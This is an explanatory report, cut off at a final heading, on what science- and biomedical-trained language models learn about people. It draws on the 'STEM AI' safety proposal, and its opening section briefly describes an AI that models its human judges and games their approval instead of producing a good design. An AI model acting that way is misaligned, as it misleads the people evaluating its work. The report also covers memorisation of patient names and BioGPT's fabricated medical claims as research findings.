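# What science and biomedical language models trained from scratch know about people

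## Training from scratch, and why it matters for judging what a model knows about people

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing, called its corpus. For most well-known models, much of the corpus comes from the web, including news, forums, fiction, and product reviews. A few research groups have instead trained models entirely or almost entirely on scientific writing. PubMedBERT (2021) and BioGPT (2022), both from Microsoft Research, learned from the abstracts of biomedical papers. BioMedLM, from Stanford University and the company MosaicML, learned from abstracts and full articles. Galactica, which Meta AI released in November 2022, learned mostly from scientific papers in every field. All four are weak by 2026 standards, but they are still useful as evidence. Their developers started from random numbers rather than an existing model, so anything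 the models learned about people came from text that researchers can identify and examine.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed confining a powerful AI system to technical subjects so that it never forms a model of the humans around it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger described a version called "STEM AI", in which developers would train the system purely on science, engineering and mathematics problems and inspect its internals to check that it was reasoning only about those subjects. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had argued for caution about human models a year earlier, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. One of their reasons was that human approval is better evidence of a good design when the system has no model of its judges. If such a system designs a transit network and the judges like it, the design is probably good, but a system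 that models the judges may instead have found what wins their approval. Nobody can tell from first principles whether a model could learn science from human writing without also learning a good deal about humans, but models trained from scratch on scientific text offer a small, imperfect test.

### How pretraining puts knowledge into a model

A model consists of a fixed design and a long list of numbers called weights. BioGPT has 347 million weights, and the largest Galactica model has 120 billion. Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. The model works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its vocabulary is the list of all its tokens. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PubMedBERT, describes the usual way to build a vocabulary. The process starts with single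 characters, then repeatedly finds the two existing pieces that most often appear side by side in the corpus and adds the joined piece to the list. It stops when the list reaches a preset size, which is about 30,000 in the standard version of BERT, Google's general-purpose model of 2018. Because the vocabulary depends on the corpus, BERT's splits the drug name naloxone into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e), while PubMedBERT's keeps it whole.

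Pretraining is then one exercise repeated an enormous number of times. A generative model, the kind that writes text, practises guessing the next token. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, give the aim as making the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all documents:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(s_j \mid s_{j-1}, s_{j-2}, \ldots, s_1)$$

Here $s_j$ is the $j$-th token of a document $n$ tokens long, and $P$ is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, training slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the sum. BioGPT's training made 200,000 of these adjustments, each based on about half a million tokens.

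An encoder such as PubMedBERT is trained to fill in missing tokens. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens in a text. Of those, it masks 80%, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The model then has to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. Encoders suit tasks such as labelling text, and developers seldom use them to generate it.

A model learns about people by predicting text, without anyone entering facts about them. If a sentence begins "Adolescents who slept less than six hours reported more", a model that gives "anxiety" a high probability as the next word will usually do better than one that gives that same probability to "limestone". Over millions of sentences, training stores regularities about adolescents in the weights, or at least regularities in what papers report about them.

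### Random weights or somebody else's

A team that wants a specialist model can train one from scratch, starting from random weights, or load a checkpoint (a set of weights saved during training) of a general model and continue training it on specialist text. The second method is called continued pretraining. In *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2024) used this method to train BERT further on text from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. They classify the resulting models as "mixed-domain" because they were trained on more than one kind of text.

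Mixing web text with scientific text does no harm for most purposes, but it makes the model poor evidence of what scientific text teaches about people. Suppose a mathematics model correctly predicts that a man will be angry after a colleague insults him. If the model started from the weights of a web-trained model, the web text is enough to explain the prediction, and the algebra papers, which contain little about how people react to insults, may have contributed nothing.

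Google's Minerva shows how large the inherited share of a score can be. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, resumed training from three checkpoints of PaLM, a general model, using mathematical web pages and preprints. The largest version went through 26 billion further tokens. That is a thin layer. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, put PaLM's own corpus at 300 billion tokens or more, and half of it, by their account, was social media conversation. The Minerva team also kept 5% of general text from PaLM's corpus in the new mixture. Because they tested PaLM as well as Minerva, it is possible to see what the technical text added:

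| Test | PaLM 540B | Minerva 540B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science problems) | 7.1% | 17.6% |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 56.5% | 58.8% |

Most of the score on competition problems came from the new text. On school word problems, the new text added 2.3 points to the score the model already had. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would credit the mathematical papers with both scores. None of these tests is about people, but knowledge of people should probably look more like the bottom row than the top one, since general text contains far more of it than mathematical text does.

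Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Llemma, an open mathematics model, by further training Code Llama, which Meta had made by training its general model Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens of code. The new mixture was 95% mathematical papers, web pages and code, and 2% general text. They took the general text from the Pile, a public collection, as a stand-in for Llama 2's training data, which Meta has not disclosed. So if Llemma turned out to know something about human behaviour, the most likely source would be Llama 2's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

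BioBERT is the standard biomedical example of a model built by further training an existing one. According to Gu and colleagues, it started from BERT's weights, which had been trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus (a collection of self-published books, much of it fiction), and was then trained on PubMed abstracts and full articles. Luo and colleagues give the same account. BioBERT also kept BERT's vocabulary, which is a useful clue to its origin, because a model that continues from a checkpoint normally keeps the old token list and a model trained from scratch usually has its own. Gu and colleagues say theirs was the first biomedical version of BERT trained only on biomedical text.

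There is not much reason to count on specialist training to remove what a model learned from earlier general text. Gu and colleagues argue that the solution training reaches depends on where it started, so continued pretraining may never completely undo the general model's starting point. They were concerned with performance on biomedical tasks, not knowledge of people, and they offer this as an argument, not a measurement of what survives. The Minerva and Llemma teams deliberately included general text in their specialist training.

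When a general model is trained further on specialist text, giving it the same test before and after measures what that text added to a model that already had general knowledge. The comparison doesn't show what a model without general knowledge would have learned from the same text, which is the question here.

### The same design with different weights

"Based on GPT-2" can mean that a model uses GPT-2's architecture or that it also starts from GPT-2's trained weights, and the two are often confused. An architecture specifies how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how they connect. It contains no knowledge, and two teams can use the same architecture with entirely different weights.

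BioGPT is a clear example of training from scratch. Luo and colleagues used the medium-sized design of GPT-2, OpenAI's general model of 2019, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They built a new vocabulary of 42,384 tokens from their own corpus and trained the model from scratch on 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts. GPT-2 medium has 355 million weights and BioGPT has 347 million. The difference of about 8 million arises because GPT-2's vocabulary has 7,873 more tokens, each of which needs 1,024 weights. The two models therefore have nearly the same design, but BioGPT inherited nothing from GPT-2's training text. BioMedLM also uses GPT-2's design without its weights.

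*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models for memorised text and errors, describes Galactica as "based off OPT" but gives no source for this. OPT is Meta's family of general models, released in May 2022. The paper reports that OPT's training corpus includes parts of the Pile and threads from the discussion site Reddit. If Galactica had started from OPT's weights, anything it knows about how people talk could come from Reddit, and it would be no more useful here than Minerva.

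The evidence suggests that Galactica was not trained from OPT's weights. Taylor and colleagues name no starting checkpoint when they describe Galactica's design and training, and they built its 50,000-token vocabulary from a random 2% of their own training data. In the abstract, the sentence reporting that Galactica beat OPT also says, in effect, that Galactica was not trained on a general corpus, which would be false if it had started from OPT. They also mention that the largest model needed an unusually gentle start to protect it from "the effects of bad initialization", a concern that fits random starting weights much better than trained ones. And the OPT family has no 120-billion-weight model that the largest Galactica could have started from.

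The mix-up probably comes from software. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, has a code library that includes `OPTForCausalLM`, which builds a model with OPT's design and fills it with whatever weights the user chooses. Galactica's design is similar enough that the sample code on its model card, Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, uses `OPTForCausalLM` to load Galactica's weights into OPT's design. The card itself describes only a Transformer (the standard design for language models) "with a few modifications". The instructions for Galactica's own Python package, PyPI's *API for the GALACTICA model*, also use `OPTForCausalLM` this way. On the page for a smaller version, Hugging Face's *galactica-6.7b*, the model is tagged "opt" and the weight files carry the note "Upload OPTForCausalLM". The two families also share a training library, metaseq. Taylor and colleagues used it to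 train Galactica, and Meta first released OPT in its repository, according to Hugging Face's *OPT* page.

### What counts as knowing about people

"Knows about people" covers three kinds of knowledge, and a model may have one without the others. Psychological knowledge is knowledge of how minds and behaviour work, as a textbook or research paper states it, such as the finding that people remember the first items of a list better than the middle ones. Social knowledge is knowledge of how people ordinarily act, speak, intend and judge. It includes knowing that someone who treads on a stranger's foot will normally apologise, and knowing the stereotypes people hold, such as the expectation that a nurse will be a woman. The third kind is knowledge of named real people, such as authors and public figures. A scientific corpus can contain many names. Galactica's developers recorded each citation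 as the cited paper's title plus an author's surname ("Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter"), so the model had to connect a person with a piece of work to predict a citation correctly.

Stating a fact about people is also different from predicting what a person will do or say. A model could define the bystander effect (people are less likely to help when others are present) yet predict that everyone in a story will rush to help a man who collapses on a crowded platform. A model trained on novels might predict the scene correctly without being able to name the effect. Different text trains the two abilities. The next token in a forum thread is often part of somebody's reply, so threads train a model to predict what people say to each other, whereas abstracts mostly train it to predict past-tense summaries of what a group did on average.

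The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because scientists are people, and a model trained on abstracts has learned from many examples to predict one narrow human behaviour, writing abstracts. Only testing can show whether this training helps it predict anything else.

### How to read a test score

Developers test a model in a few standard ways, and the scores mean different things. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains the question but no worked examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes a few examples with answers, but the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task. The model can learn new material from those examples, so a fine-tuned score on a psychology exam would not show that the original corpus taught it psychology.

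Some of Galactica's zero-shot scores need qualifying, because the model had already been trained on questions of the same type. Taylor and colleagues converted the training questions from many existing benchmarks into text and included them in the pretraining corpus. They mark results on those benchmarks as "in-domain".

Scores can also understate what a model knows. Taylor and colleagues had Galactica complete biomedical facts from a collection called BioLAMA, and the largest model got 8.0%, barely better than the 7.2% of a model with a hundredth of the weights. Scores on most of their other probes rose steadily with size, and they suspect that the zero-shot prompt, rather than a lack of knowledge, kept the BioLAMA score low.

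Any multiple-choice score needs to be compared with the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options. A model can score below that level. In tests by Azerbayev and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight Code Llama got 9.4% on 32 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, largely because it failed to finish its reasoning with a valid answer. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics it had learned. A small model trained only on abstracts has rarely seen an exam question, so it could fail a psychology test in the same way.

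Chance level can be too generous a hurdle as well. PubMedQA is a test that pairs a research question with the relevant abstract and asks for yes, no or maybe. Guessing at random would earn 33%, but the right answer is yes for about 55.2% of the questions, so a program that always answered yes would earn that much. Laï-king and Paroubek fine-tuned BERT and nine biomedical descendants of it on PubMedQA, and all ten came out between 54.7% and 55.3%. It looks very much as if they had learned to answer yes. (PubMedQA also supplies the abstract, so even a good score on it shows reading more than recall.)

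Finally, a test has a limited number of questions, and a different set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions the usual size of this sampling error, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

After fine-tuning, BioGPT answered 391 of PubMedQA's 500 test questions correctly, or 78.2%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.782 \times 0.218 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points, so the customary margin of two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 74.5% to 81.9%. Taylor and colleagues report 77.6% for Galactica, or 388 correct answers, three fewer than BioGPT. Both teams announced a record in 2022.

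The margin of error is very wide when a test has few questions. On the 32 SAT questions, random guessing has a standard error of 7.7 points, so a score anywhere from about 10% to 40% is compatible with knowing nothing. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, not for whether they were good questions or whether they appeared in the model's training data.

### Two ways in for general text

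General writing about people can reach a science model through its starting weights or its training corpus. Training from scratch rules out only the starting weights, because developers still choose the corpus. SciBERT's developers trained their encoder for scientific text from scratch, with its own vocabulary, but as Gu and colleagues note, they still mixed biomedicine and computer science in the corpus. They could have added general text, such as novels, in the same way. Galactica's developers also started from random weights, and they included some general text, such as Wikipedia. So if Galactica correctly answers a question about everyday life, the answer can't have come from an earlier web-trained model, but it could have come from the papers or from Wikipedia, and only a corpus without general text can settle which.

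## PubMedBERT and BioGPT: models trained on abstracts alone

PubMedBERT and BioGPT were trained only on PubMed abstracts, the short summaries at the head of research papers, with no encyclopedia, web pages or fiction. Whatever these models know about people came from those abstracts or from later fine-tuning. Nearly every published score for PubMedBERT comes from a fine-tuned version.

### The two training sets

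For PubMedBERT, Gu and colleagues downloaded PubMed's abstracts in February 2020, which came to over 4 billion words. They dropped every abstract shorter than 128 words to reduce noise, leaving 14 million abstracts and 3.2 billion words. For BioGPT, Luo and colleagues took all the PubMed records updated before 2021, dropped those with no abstract, and kept 15 million. BioGPT's text therefore covers most of the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, while PubMedBERT's stops as the pandemic begins.

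A PubMed record also includes the authors' names, the journal's name and a set of subject headings. Neither team says whether it trained on these. Luo and colleagues describe each item as a title plus an abstract, and Gu and colleagues describe theirs as abstracts, so both teams very probably left out the author lists. If they did, neither model had to predict who wrote a paper, whereas Galactica had to do so for its citations.

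Excluding records without abstracts probably also removed some people from the training data. PubMed indexes obituaries, tributes and editorials, which usually have no abstract and are among the few places where medical journals write about individuals at length.

Gu and colleagues trained a second version of PubMedBERT on abstracts plus full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for a total of 16.8 billion words. With the usual amount of training, this version did slightly worse than the first on their biomedical tests, but with 60% more training it did slightly better (81.5 against 81.2 on their summary score). Other researchers often call both versions PubMedBERT. The medical exam results below come from the second version.

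### People as abstracts describe them

A good part of PubMed concerns the mind. *The landscape of biomedical research* puts the database at over 35 million papers, 21 million of them with abstracts in English. *Improving overlay maps of science* (2021) sorted about 3.3 million articles from 2018 to 2020 into fields, and psychiatry was among the largest, alongside cell biology, pharmacology, and neuroscience and neurology. This ranking covers only three years and doesn't show what share of the articles concerned psychiatry. But even if only 3% of PubMedBERT's abstracts dealt with psychiatry or psychology, that would be 420,000 abstracts and roughly 96 million words.

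Most of this text describes people in groups. The abstract of a clinical trial gives the number of participants and their ages, diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. Abstracts from psychiatry and psychology have the same form and report, for example, how often depression follows childhood abuse or whether therapy reduces panic attacks. A model has to learn a good deal about psychology to predict this text well.

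Social knowledge is harder to get from abstracts. Many deal with bullying, burnout, stigma and divorce, but an abstract on bullying will report that bullied pupils had more symptoms of anxiety. It will leave out the taunt, the other child's reply and what the teacher said. Case reports do describe individual people ("a 34-year-old woman presented with..."), but they omit the person's name and usually most of their life.

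The personal names that do appear in abstracts are mostly parts of terms such as Parkinson's disease, Crohn's disease, Down syndrome, the Likert scale and the Beck Depression Inventory. A model trained to predict the words around "Beck" will learn that the inventory is a questionnaire and that high scores mean worse depression. Little in the text would teach it that Aaron Beck was an American psychiatrist. But PubMed also indexes journals on the history of medicine, so either model may have learned some biographical details.

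All of this is inferred from the kind of text the two teams used, so it covers only what the models had a chance to learn. Finding out what they learned requires testing them.

### Hiding whole words

PubMedBERT has 12 layers and about 100 million weights, the same as the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT. BERT's original masking procedure picks the tokens to hide one at a time, so it may hide only part of a word. BERT's vocabulary splits "lymphoma" into l-ym-ph-oma, and if training hides only "ph", the model can guess it from the remaining pieces. Gu and colleagues, who developed PubMedBERT, instead hid every piece of a chosen word, a method called whole-word masking, so the model had to rely on the rest of the sentence. If "crowds" is hidden in "Patients with panic disorder avoided crowds because they feared another attack", the model has to use whatever it has learned about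 panic disorder. Whole-word masking raised PubMedBERT's summary score from 79.6 to 81.2.

PubMedBERT was also trained to judge whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original document. Other researchers had questioned whether this helps, but Gu and colleagues kept it so that they could compare their model fairly with earlier ones.

To show the effect of a vocabulary built from PubMed, they list 17 biomedical terms. BERT's vocabulary contains 6 of the 17 as whole words, SciBERT's contains 10, and PubMedBERT's contains all of them. Some examples:

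| Term | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lithium | whole | whole | whole |
| hypertension | hyper-tension | whole | whole |
| lymphoma | l-ym-ph-oma | whole | whole |
| clonidine | cl-oni-dine | clon-idine | whole |
| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyl-transferase | whole |

The 17 terms are names of diseases, drugs, genes, a cell type and a part of the body. None is a surname or a psychological term. Only common strings of letters get their own tokens, so "Parkinson" and "Alzheimer" should easily have them, while most scientists' surnames should be split into several tokens. Any given name can be checked in the published vocabulary file. A whole token for "Parkinson" would only show that the word is common in abstracts, and it is common because of the disease, not because of James Parkinson.

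PubMedBERT also has a handicap with names. After preliminary experiments in which keeping capitals made little difference to results on their biomedical tests, Gu and colleagues converted all the text to lower case. The model therefore receives the same token for the surname Young as for the adjective in "young adults", and can distinguish them only by the surrounding words.

### Finding the patients in a trial report

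Comparing PubMedBERT with BERT is a convenient way to study how training text affects what a model learns. The two models have the same design, and their corpora are almost the same size. PubMedBERT's contains 3.2 billion words of abstracts, and BERT's contains 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. PubMedBERT had about twice as much training, but most of the difference between their scores on a test of knowledge about people would probably still be due to the text.

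Gu and colleagues compared the two on 13 datasets, but only one of these, EBM PICO, has much to do with people. It consists of 5,000 clinical trial abstracts in which human annotators marked the words that describe the participants (such as "diabetic patients"), the treatment (insulin) and the outcome (blood glucose levels). After fine-tuning on 4,300 of the abstracts, a model has to mark the same kinds of words in abstracts it has not seen. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed words and wrongly marked ones.

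On trial reports, PubMedBERT scored 73.4, BERT 72.3, and RoBERTa, a general model trained on much more web text, 73.0. On a test of how chemicals affect proteins, they scored 77.2, 71.9 and 73.0. Training on abstracts instead of general text therefore improved on BERT's score by more than five points for proteins and about one for trial reports. Models may learn most of what they need to recognise a description of patients from general English. Or all three may have learned the task from the 4,300 labelled abstracts, regardless of their earlier training. The trial-report score also averages participants, treatments and outcomes, so the result for participants alone could be different.

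Another of their experiments tests more directly whether general text helps. They trained a version of the model on Wikipedia and books first and then on PubMed, keeping PubMedBERT's vocabulary and the same total amount of computing. It scored 73.8 on EBM PICO, against 73.4 for the model trained only on PubMed. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, so the lack of general text was no obvious disadvantage, at least on this task. But the task is modest, since the abstract already describes the patients and the model only has to find the description.

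The other 12 datasets cover chemicals, genes, diseases, drug interactions, sentence similarity, cancer biology, and research questions that come with the relevant text. Several test "named entity recognition", which in most fields includes finding the names of people but here means finding the names of chemicals, diseases and genes. Nothing in the set tests stereotypes, everyday social reasoning or knowledge of real individuals.

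### Psychiatry questions from Indian medical exams

The best published evidence on PubMedBERT and psychology comes from exam questions. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 multiple-choice questions of the kind Indian doctors face when applying for postgraduate training. The questions cover 21 subjects and have four options each, so chance accuracy is 25%. The 182,822 questions for fine-tuning come from mock exams and online practice tests. The evaluation questions come from two real national entrance exams, AIIMS and NEET, and the researchers removed any that were nearly identical to others in the collection.

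An encoder cannot write out an answer, so the researchers turned each question into four inputs, one for each option. The model gave each pairing a score, and the highest score counted as its answer. In some runs they also supplied a passage that a search system had retrieved from PubMed or Wikipedia. The best results came from PubMedBERT with PubMed passages, and for that system alone they give accuracy by subject:

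| Subject | AIIMS questions | NEET questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatry | 67% | 56% |
| Ophthalmology | 60% | 51% |
| Forensic medicine | 48% | 35% |
| Pharmacology | 46% | 46% |
| Preventive and social medicine | 44% | 35% |
| Anatomy | 40% | 39% |
| All subjects | 47% | 43% |

Psychiatry had the highest score of any named subject on both exams. A score of 67% is far above chance but would be modest for a doctor, since the top human candidates average about 90% overall. On its face, this is what one would expect if a model had absorbed textbook knowledge about mental disorders from the research literature.

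The knowledge could have come from several other places. The model was trained on more than 180,000 practice questions, and if roughly the usual proportion covered psychiatry, it could have learned many of the facts from them. It was also given a PubMed passage with each question. Even without these two problems, the score would not isolate what the model learned from abstracts, because this version of PubMedBERT was trained on full articles.

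The overall scores give some idea of how much each of these contributed. Without passages, fine-tuned BERT got 33% of the AIIMS questions right and fine-tuned PubMedBERT got 41%. With PubMed passages, PubMedBERT got 47%. So general text plus practice questions gave about 8 points above guessing, replacing general text with biomedical text added another 8, and the passages added 6. On the NEET questions the corresponding figures are 10, 5 and 3. Pal and colleagues do not give BERT's score by subject, so the same breakdown isn't possible for psychiatry. If BERT also did best on psychiatry, the psychiatry questions were probably easier. They may well have been, because psychiatric terms are distinctive and a question about hearing voices quickly narrows the options.

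The 11-point gap between the two psychiatry scores is another reason not to rely on the exact figure. If the AIIMS set contained 100 psychiatry questions, for instance, two standard errors would be about 9 points either way.

The low score for preventive and social medicine is weak evidence about the model's social knowledge, because in Indian medical schools this subject is mostly public health, including epidemiology, vaccination programmes and statistics. Pal and colleagues reprint one such question that the model got wrong. It gives the mean blood glucose of a normally distributed sample and asks what percentage of people are above the mean. The answer is 50, but the model picked 34. This is a failure of arithmetic, a weakness the researchers also found when they examined about 100 of the model's mistakes.

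### Patients' names in hospital notes

Published abstracts almost never name patients, but hospital notes do, and an experiment with such notes gives some idea of what it takes for an encoder to learn a name. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on its patients' records. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from which the curators had removed the names, and filled the gaps with random names from US population data to make the notes realistic without endangering anyone's privacy. Of 46,520 patients, 27,906 appeared by name in at least one note. The researchers then trained existing encoders further on the notes. Most of these started from BERT, and one from PubMedBERT.

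To test whether a model had connected patients with their illnesses, the researchers gave it a sentence of the form "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ..." and checked how well each possible condition fitted the blank. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a condition the patient has above one the patient does not have, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that started from PubMedBERT had learned almost nothing about which patients had which conditions. For conditions taken from billing codes, it scored 0.583 with the name in the sentence and 0.544 without it. For conditions taken from the text of the notes, it scored 0.592 with the name and 0.628 without. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without a model, scored 0.926 for the billing codes and 0.933 for the notes.

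The PubMedBERT-based model could not even recognise patients' names. Lehman and colleagues hid either the first name or the surname and checked whether the model predicted the hidden part better for patients who appeared in the notes than for those who didn't. It scored 0.501 on first names and 0.504 on surnames, which is chance.

The models had little to learn from, since only about 10,000 of the 77 million sentences in the notes contained both a patient's first name and surname. When Lehman and colleagues replaced the notes with artificial sentences that all stated a full name and a condition, the score for recognising surnames rose to 0.733. The AUC for conditions taken from the text rose to 0.784, still below the AUC from ranking conditions by frequency.

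The names that often recur in nearly the same wording in published abstracts are those of diseases, tests and statistical methods. If the result from hospital notes carries over, PubMedBERT should have learned these names well and learned almost nothing about a researcher mentioned in passing in two or three abstracts. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment measured names in hospital notes, not in PubMed.

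The poor recall of names that Lehman and colleagues found also applies only to encoders and to fairly simple extraction methods. They tried a more elaborate method, generating text with the models and searching it for names, but called the results inconclusive. They also warned that GPT-type models may be more prone to memorising their training text. BioGPT is a model of this type, so the result for encoders doesn't show that it would recall names poorly too.

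### BioGPT's own sentences

BioGPT generates text, so researchers can examine what it writes from a short prompt. Luo and colleagues prompted BioGPT and GPT-2 medium, a general model with the same design, with the names of drugs and of the proteins that drugs act on. They also tried five prompts about COVID-19. They judged whether the outputs were meaningful and fluent without using a numerical measure, and they print 12 pairs of outputs as examples. These examples illustrate how the two models differ, but they don't show how often they differ or which is more accurate.

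Still, the two models wrote about very different subjects. Given the name of the veterinary sedative xylazine, GPT-2 wrote a lurid and apparently invented story in which a named professor dies. Given "Psoralen", a compound used to treat skin disease, it treated the word as the name of a city and wrote about God and salvation. Given the code name of an experimental drug, it produced a reference to an essay on the war on terror, including its editors. BioGPT treated each of these prompts as a medical term, and none of its 12 samples names an individual.

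The people in BioGPT's samples appear as patients. Its text on the prostate cancer drug bicalutamide mentions "men who have not progressed" on chemotherapy and patients who are not eligible for it. Elsewhere it mentions patients with suspected or confirmed infection. As in abstracts, these people are defined by a diagnosis and a stage of treatment. Every prompt in this experiment was medical, and none was an opening such as "The man apologised because", so the samples don't show whether BioGPT can write about anything else.

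The samples also show that BioGPT can write fluently and be wrong, so a fluent sentence about human behaviour is weak evidence that it knows the subject. It described apricitabine as an approved treatment for blood cancers, but apricitabine is an experimental HIV drug. One COVID-19 sample gives more than 800,000 cases and more than 800,000 deaths, which would mean nearly everyone who caught the disease died. Another gives 390,000 infections and 250,000 deaths.

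The remaining tasks in the BioGPT paper are extracting relations between drugs, diseases and proteins, answering PubMedQA questions, and classifying cancer abstracts. Like the PubMedBERT paper, it reports no test of stereotypes or everyday social understanding.

### Ghosts, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine

In March 2023, after Microsoft had announced on Twitter that BioGPT had reached "human parity", reporters at Futurism tested the model on questions where a careless answer could do harm, and on some absurd ones. When they asked how many ghosts haunt an American hospital, BioGPT cited non-existent data from the American Hospital Association and gave an average of 1.4. When they asked how ghosts affect the length of a hospital stay, it replied that patients who see the ghosts of relatives "have worse outcomes while those who see unrelated ghosts do not".

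When Futurism asked BioGPT about vaccines and autism, the model generated the false statement that "vaccines are one of the possible causes of autism". After a slight change of wording, the answer was that there is no connection, but it included the false claim that the United States had withdrawn the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over concerns about autism. The answer to a third wording described a recent report of a possible link from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had made no such report. Futurism also found made-up citations and studies in BioGPT's output.

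Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital ghosts?* and Science Times' *How Reliable Is Microsoft's Medical AI?* (2023) repeated these examples, so the three articles report a single informal test. Futurism does not say how many questions its reporters asked, how they chose which answers to print, or which version of BioGPT they used. The reporters did not ask a general model of similar size the same questions, so there is no way to tell whether training on abstracts made the answers better or worse.

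The answers are what one would expect from the training text. The ghost answers are written like research findings, with an average, two groups of patients and a difference in outcome. Most adults would see at once, from ordinary experience, that the question was a joke or rested on a false premise. A model can rarely learn to recognize such questions from abstracts, because nearly all abstracts address questions that somebody thought worth studying.

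The literature on vaccines may be part of the problem. PubMed contains many studies that looked for a link with autism and found none, and their abstracts have to mention the suspected link to reject it. The words "vaccines", "autism" and "possible link" therefore often appear together in the text from which a model learns which words go together. BioGPT's contradictory replies suggest that it had not reliably learned that most of these papers reject the link.

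Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors and politicians promoted early in the pandemic, raises a similar question about how changes in medical opinion affect a model's output. When Luo and colleagues gave BioGPT the prompt "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is", it continued with hydroxychloroquine. They presented this as a success and noted that MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, mentions the drug. But Futurism pointed out that the page warns that the drug is unlikely to work and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cancelled its emergency authorisation. Hoifung Poon, one of BioGPT's developers, replied that the training text dated from before most studies of effective treatments. Futurism answered that the FDA had acted in June 2020, and that papers reflecting the new consensus were in PubMed by the end of that year.

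BioGPT's corpus would have included hopeful abstracts from the spring of 2020 and discouraging ones from later that year, and BioGPT was trained to predict all of them. A person reading the same papers in order would notice that the researchers had changed their minds. Luo and colleagues describe nothing in BioGPT's training that put the abstracts in date order or gave later ones more weight.

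## BioMedLM: a model trained on full biomedical articles

BioMedLM, released in December 2022, is a generative model with 2.7 billion weights, nearly eight times as many as BioGPT. Its developers trained it on full biomedical articles as well as abstracts (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024, *BioMedLM*). Full articles contain writing about people that abstracts have no room for, such as patients' histories and quotations from interviews. BioMedLM therefore had a better chance than BioGPT of picking up social knowledge, but its developers report no test of whether it did.

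### The training text

Bolton and colleagues used only the two PubMed parts of the Pile, a public text collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists 3,098,931 full articles from PubMed Central and 15,518,009 abstracts in these parts. The articles are so much longer than the abstracts that they make up about 82% of the text by size. The two parts should overlap very little, because EleutherAI left out the abstract of any paper already in PubMed Central.

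Together they contain 34.6 billion tokens. BioMedLM was trained on 300 billion tokens in total, or 8.67 passes through the text. EleutherAI collected the text in the summer of 2020, so it stops a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, more than two years before the model's release.

BioMedLM can process only 1,024 tokens at a time. Based on the sizes given for PubMed Central in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an average article has more than 9,000 tokens, so the model could never process a whole one at once. This matters little for a two-sentence quotation, but more for a long case history, where a patient's childhood and eventual breakdown may fall in separate stretches of text that the model had no way to connect.

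### People in full articles

An abstract reduces a case report to a few lines, but the full report can run to several pages. A psychiatric report might describe a man's marriage, his job, the quarrel that came before his illness and what he told the doctor about it. Although it leaves out his name, it follows him through a series of events and gives his reasons for what he did, so it is closer to a short story than to an abstract.

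Researchers in nursing, public health and medical education also interview people and publish what they say. A study of cancer patients might quote a woman who hid her diagnosis from her mother "because she'd only worry". A model that predicts the end of that sentence well has gained some social knowledge about why people keep bad news to themselves.

Many articles also reproduce their research materials, such as questionnaire items on anxiety or loneliness. A paper on child development may retell the story psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. In the story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. The paper will also give the right answer (the basket) and the age at which most children answer correctly. If BioMedLM answered "the basket", it might only be repeating such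 a paper, so a fair test would need new stories.

Most of the personal names in an article are in its reference list and acknowledgements. A reference that pairs "Beck AT" with a title about cognitive therapy gives a model some reason to treat Beck as a person who wrote about depression, which the name "Beck Depression Inventory" alone does not. Acknowledgements name colleagues and assistants, most of whom appear in very few papers.

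The share of the corpus made up of case reports or interviews is unknown. Biderman and colleagues confirmed that both PubMed parts include papers that study race, gender, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation, but they did not count them. Gao and colleagues print two randomly chosen extracts from each part. The full-text extracts concern knee replacement and the qualities that a profession in New Zealand wants in its new graduates. The abstracts concern sleep and memory in people with epilepsy, and nerve cells in mice. Three of the four extracts are about people, but four are far too few to estimate a proportion.

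### What survived EleutherAI's processing

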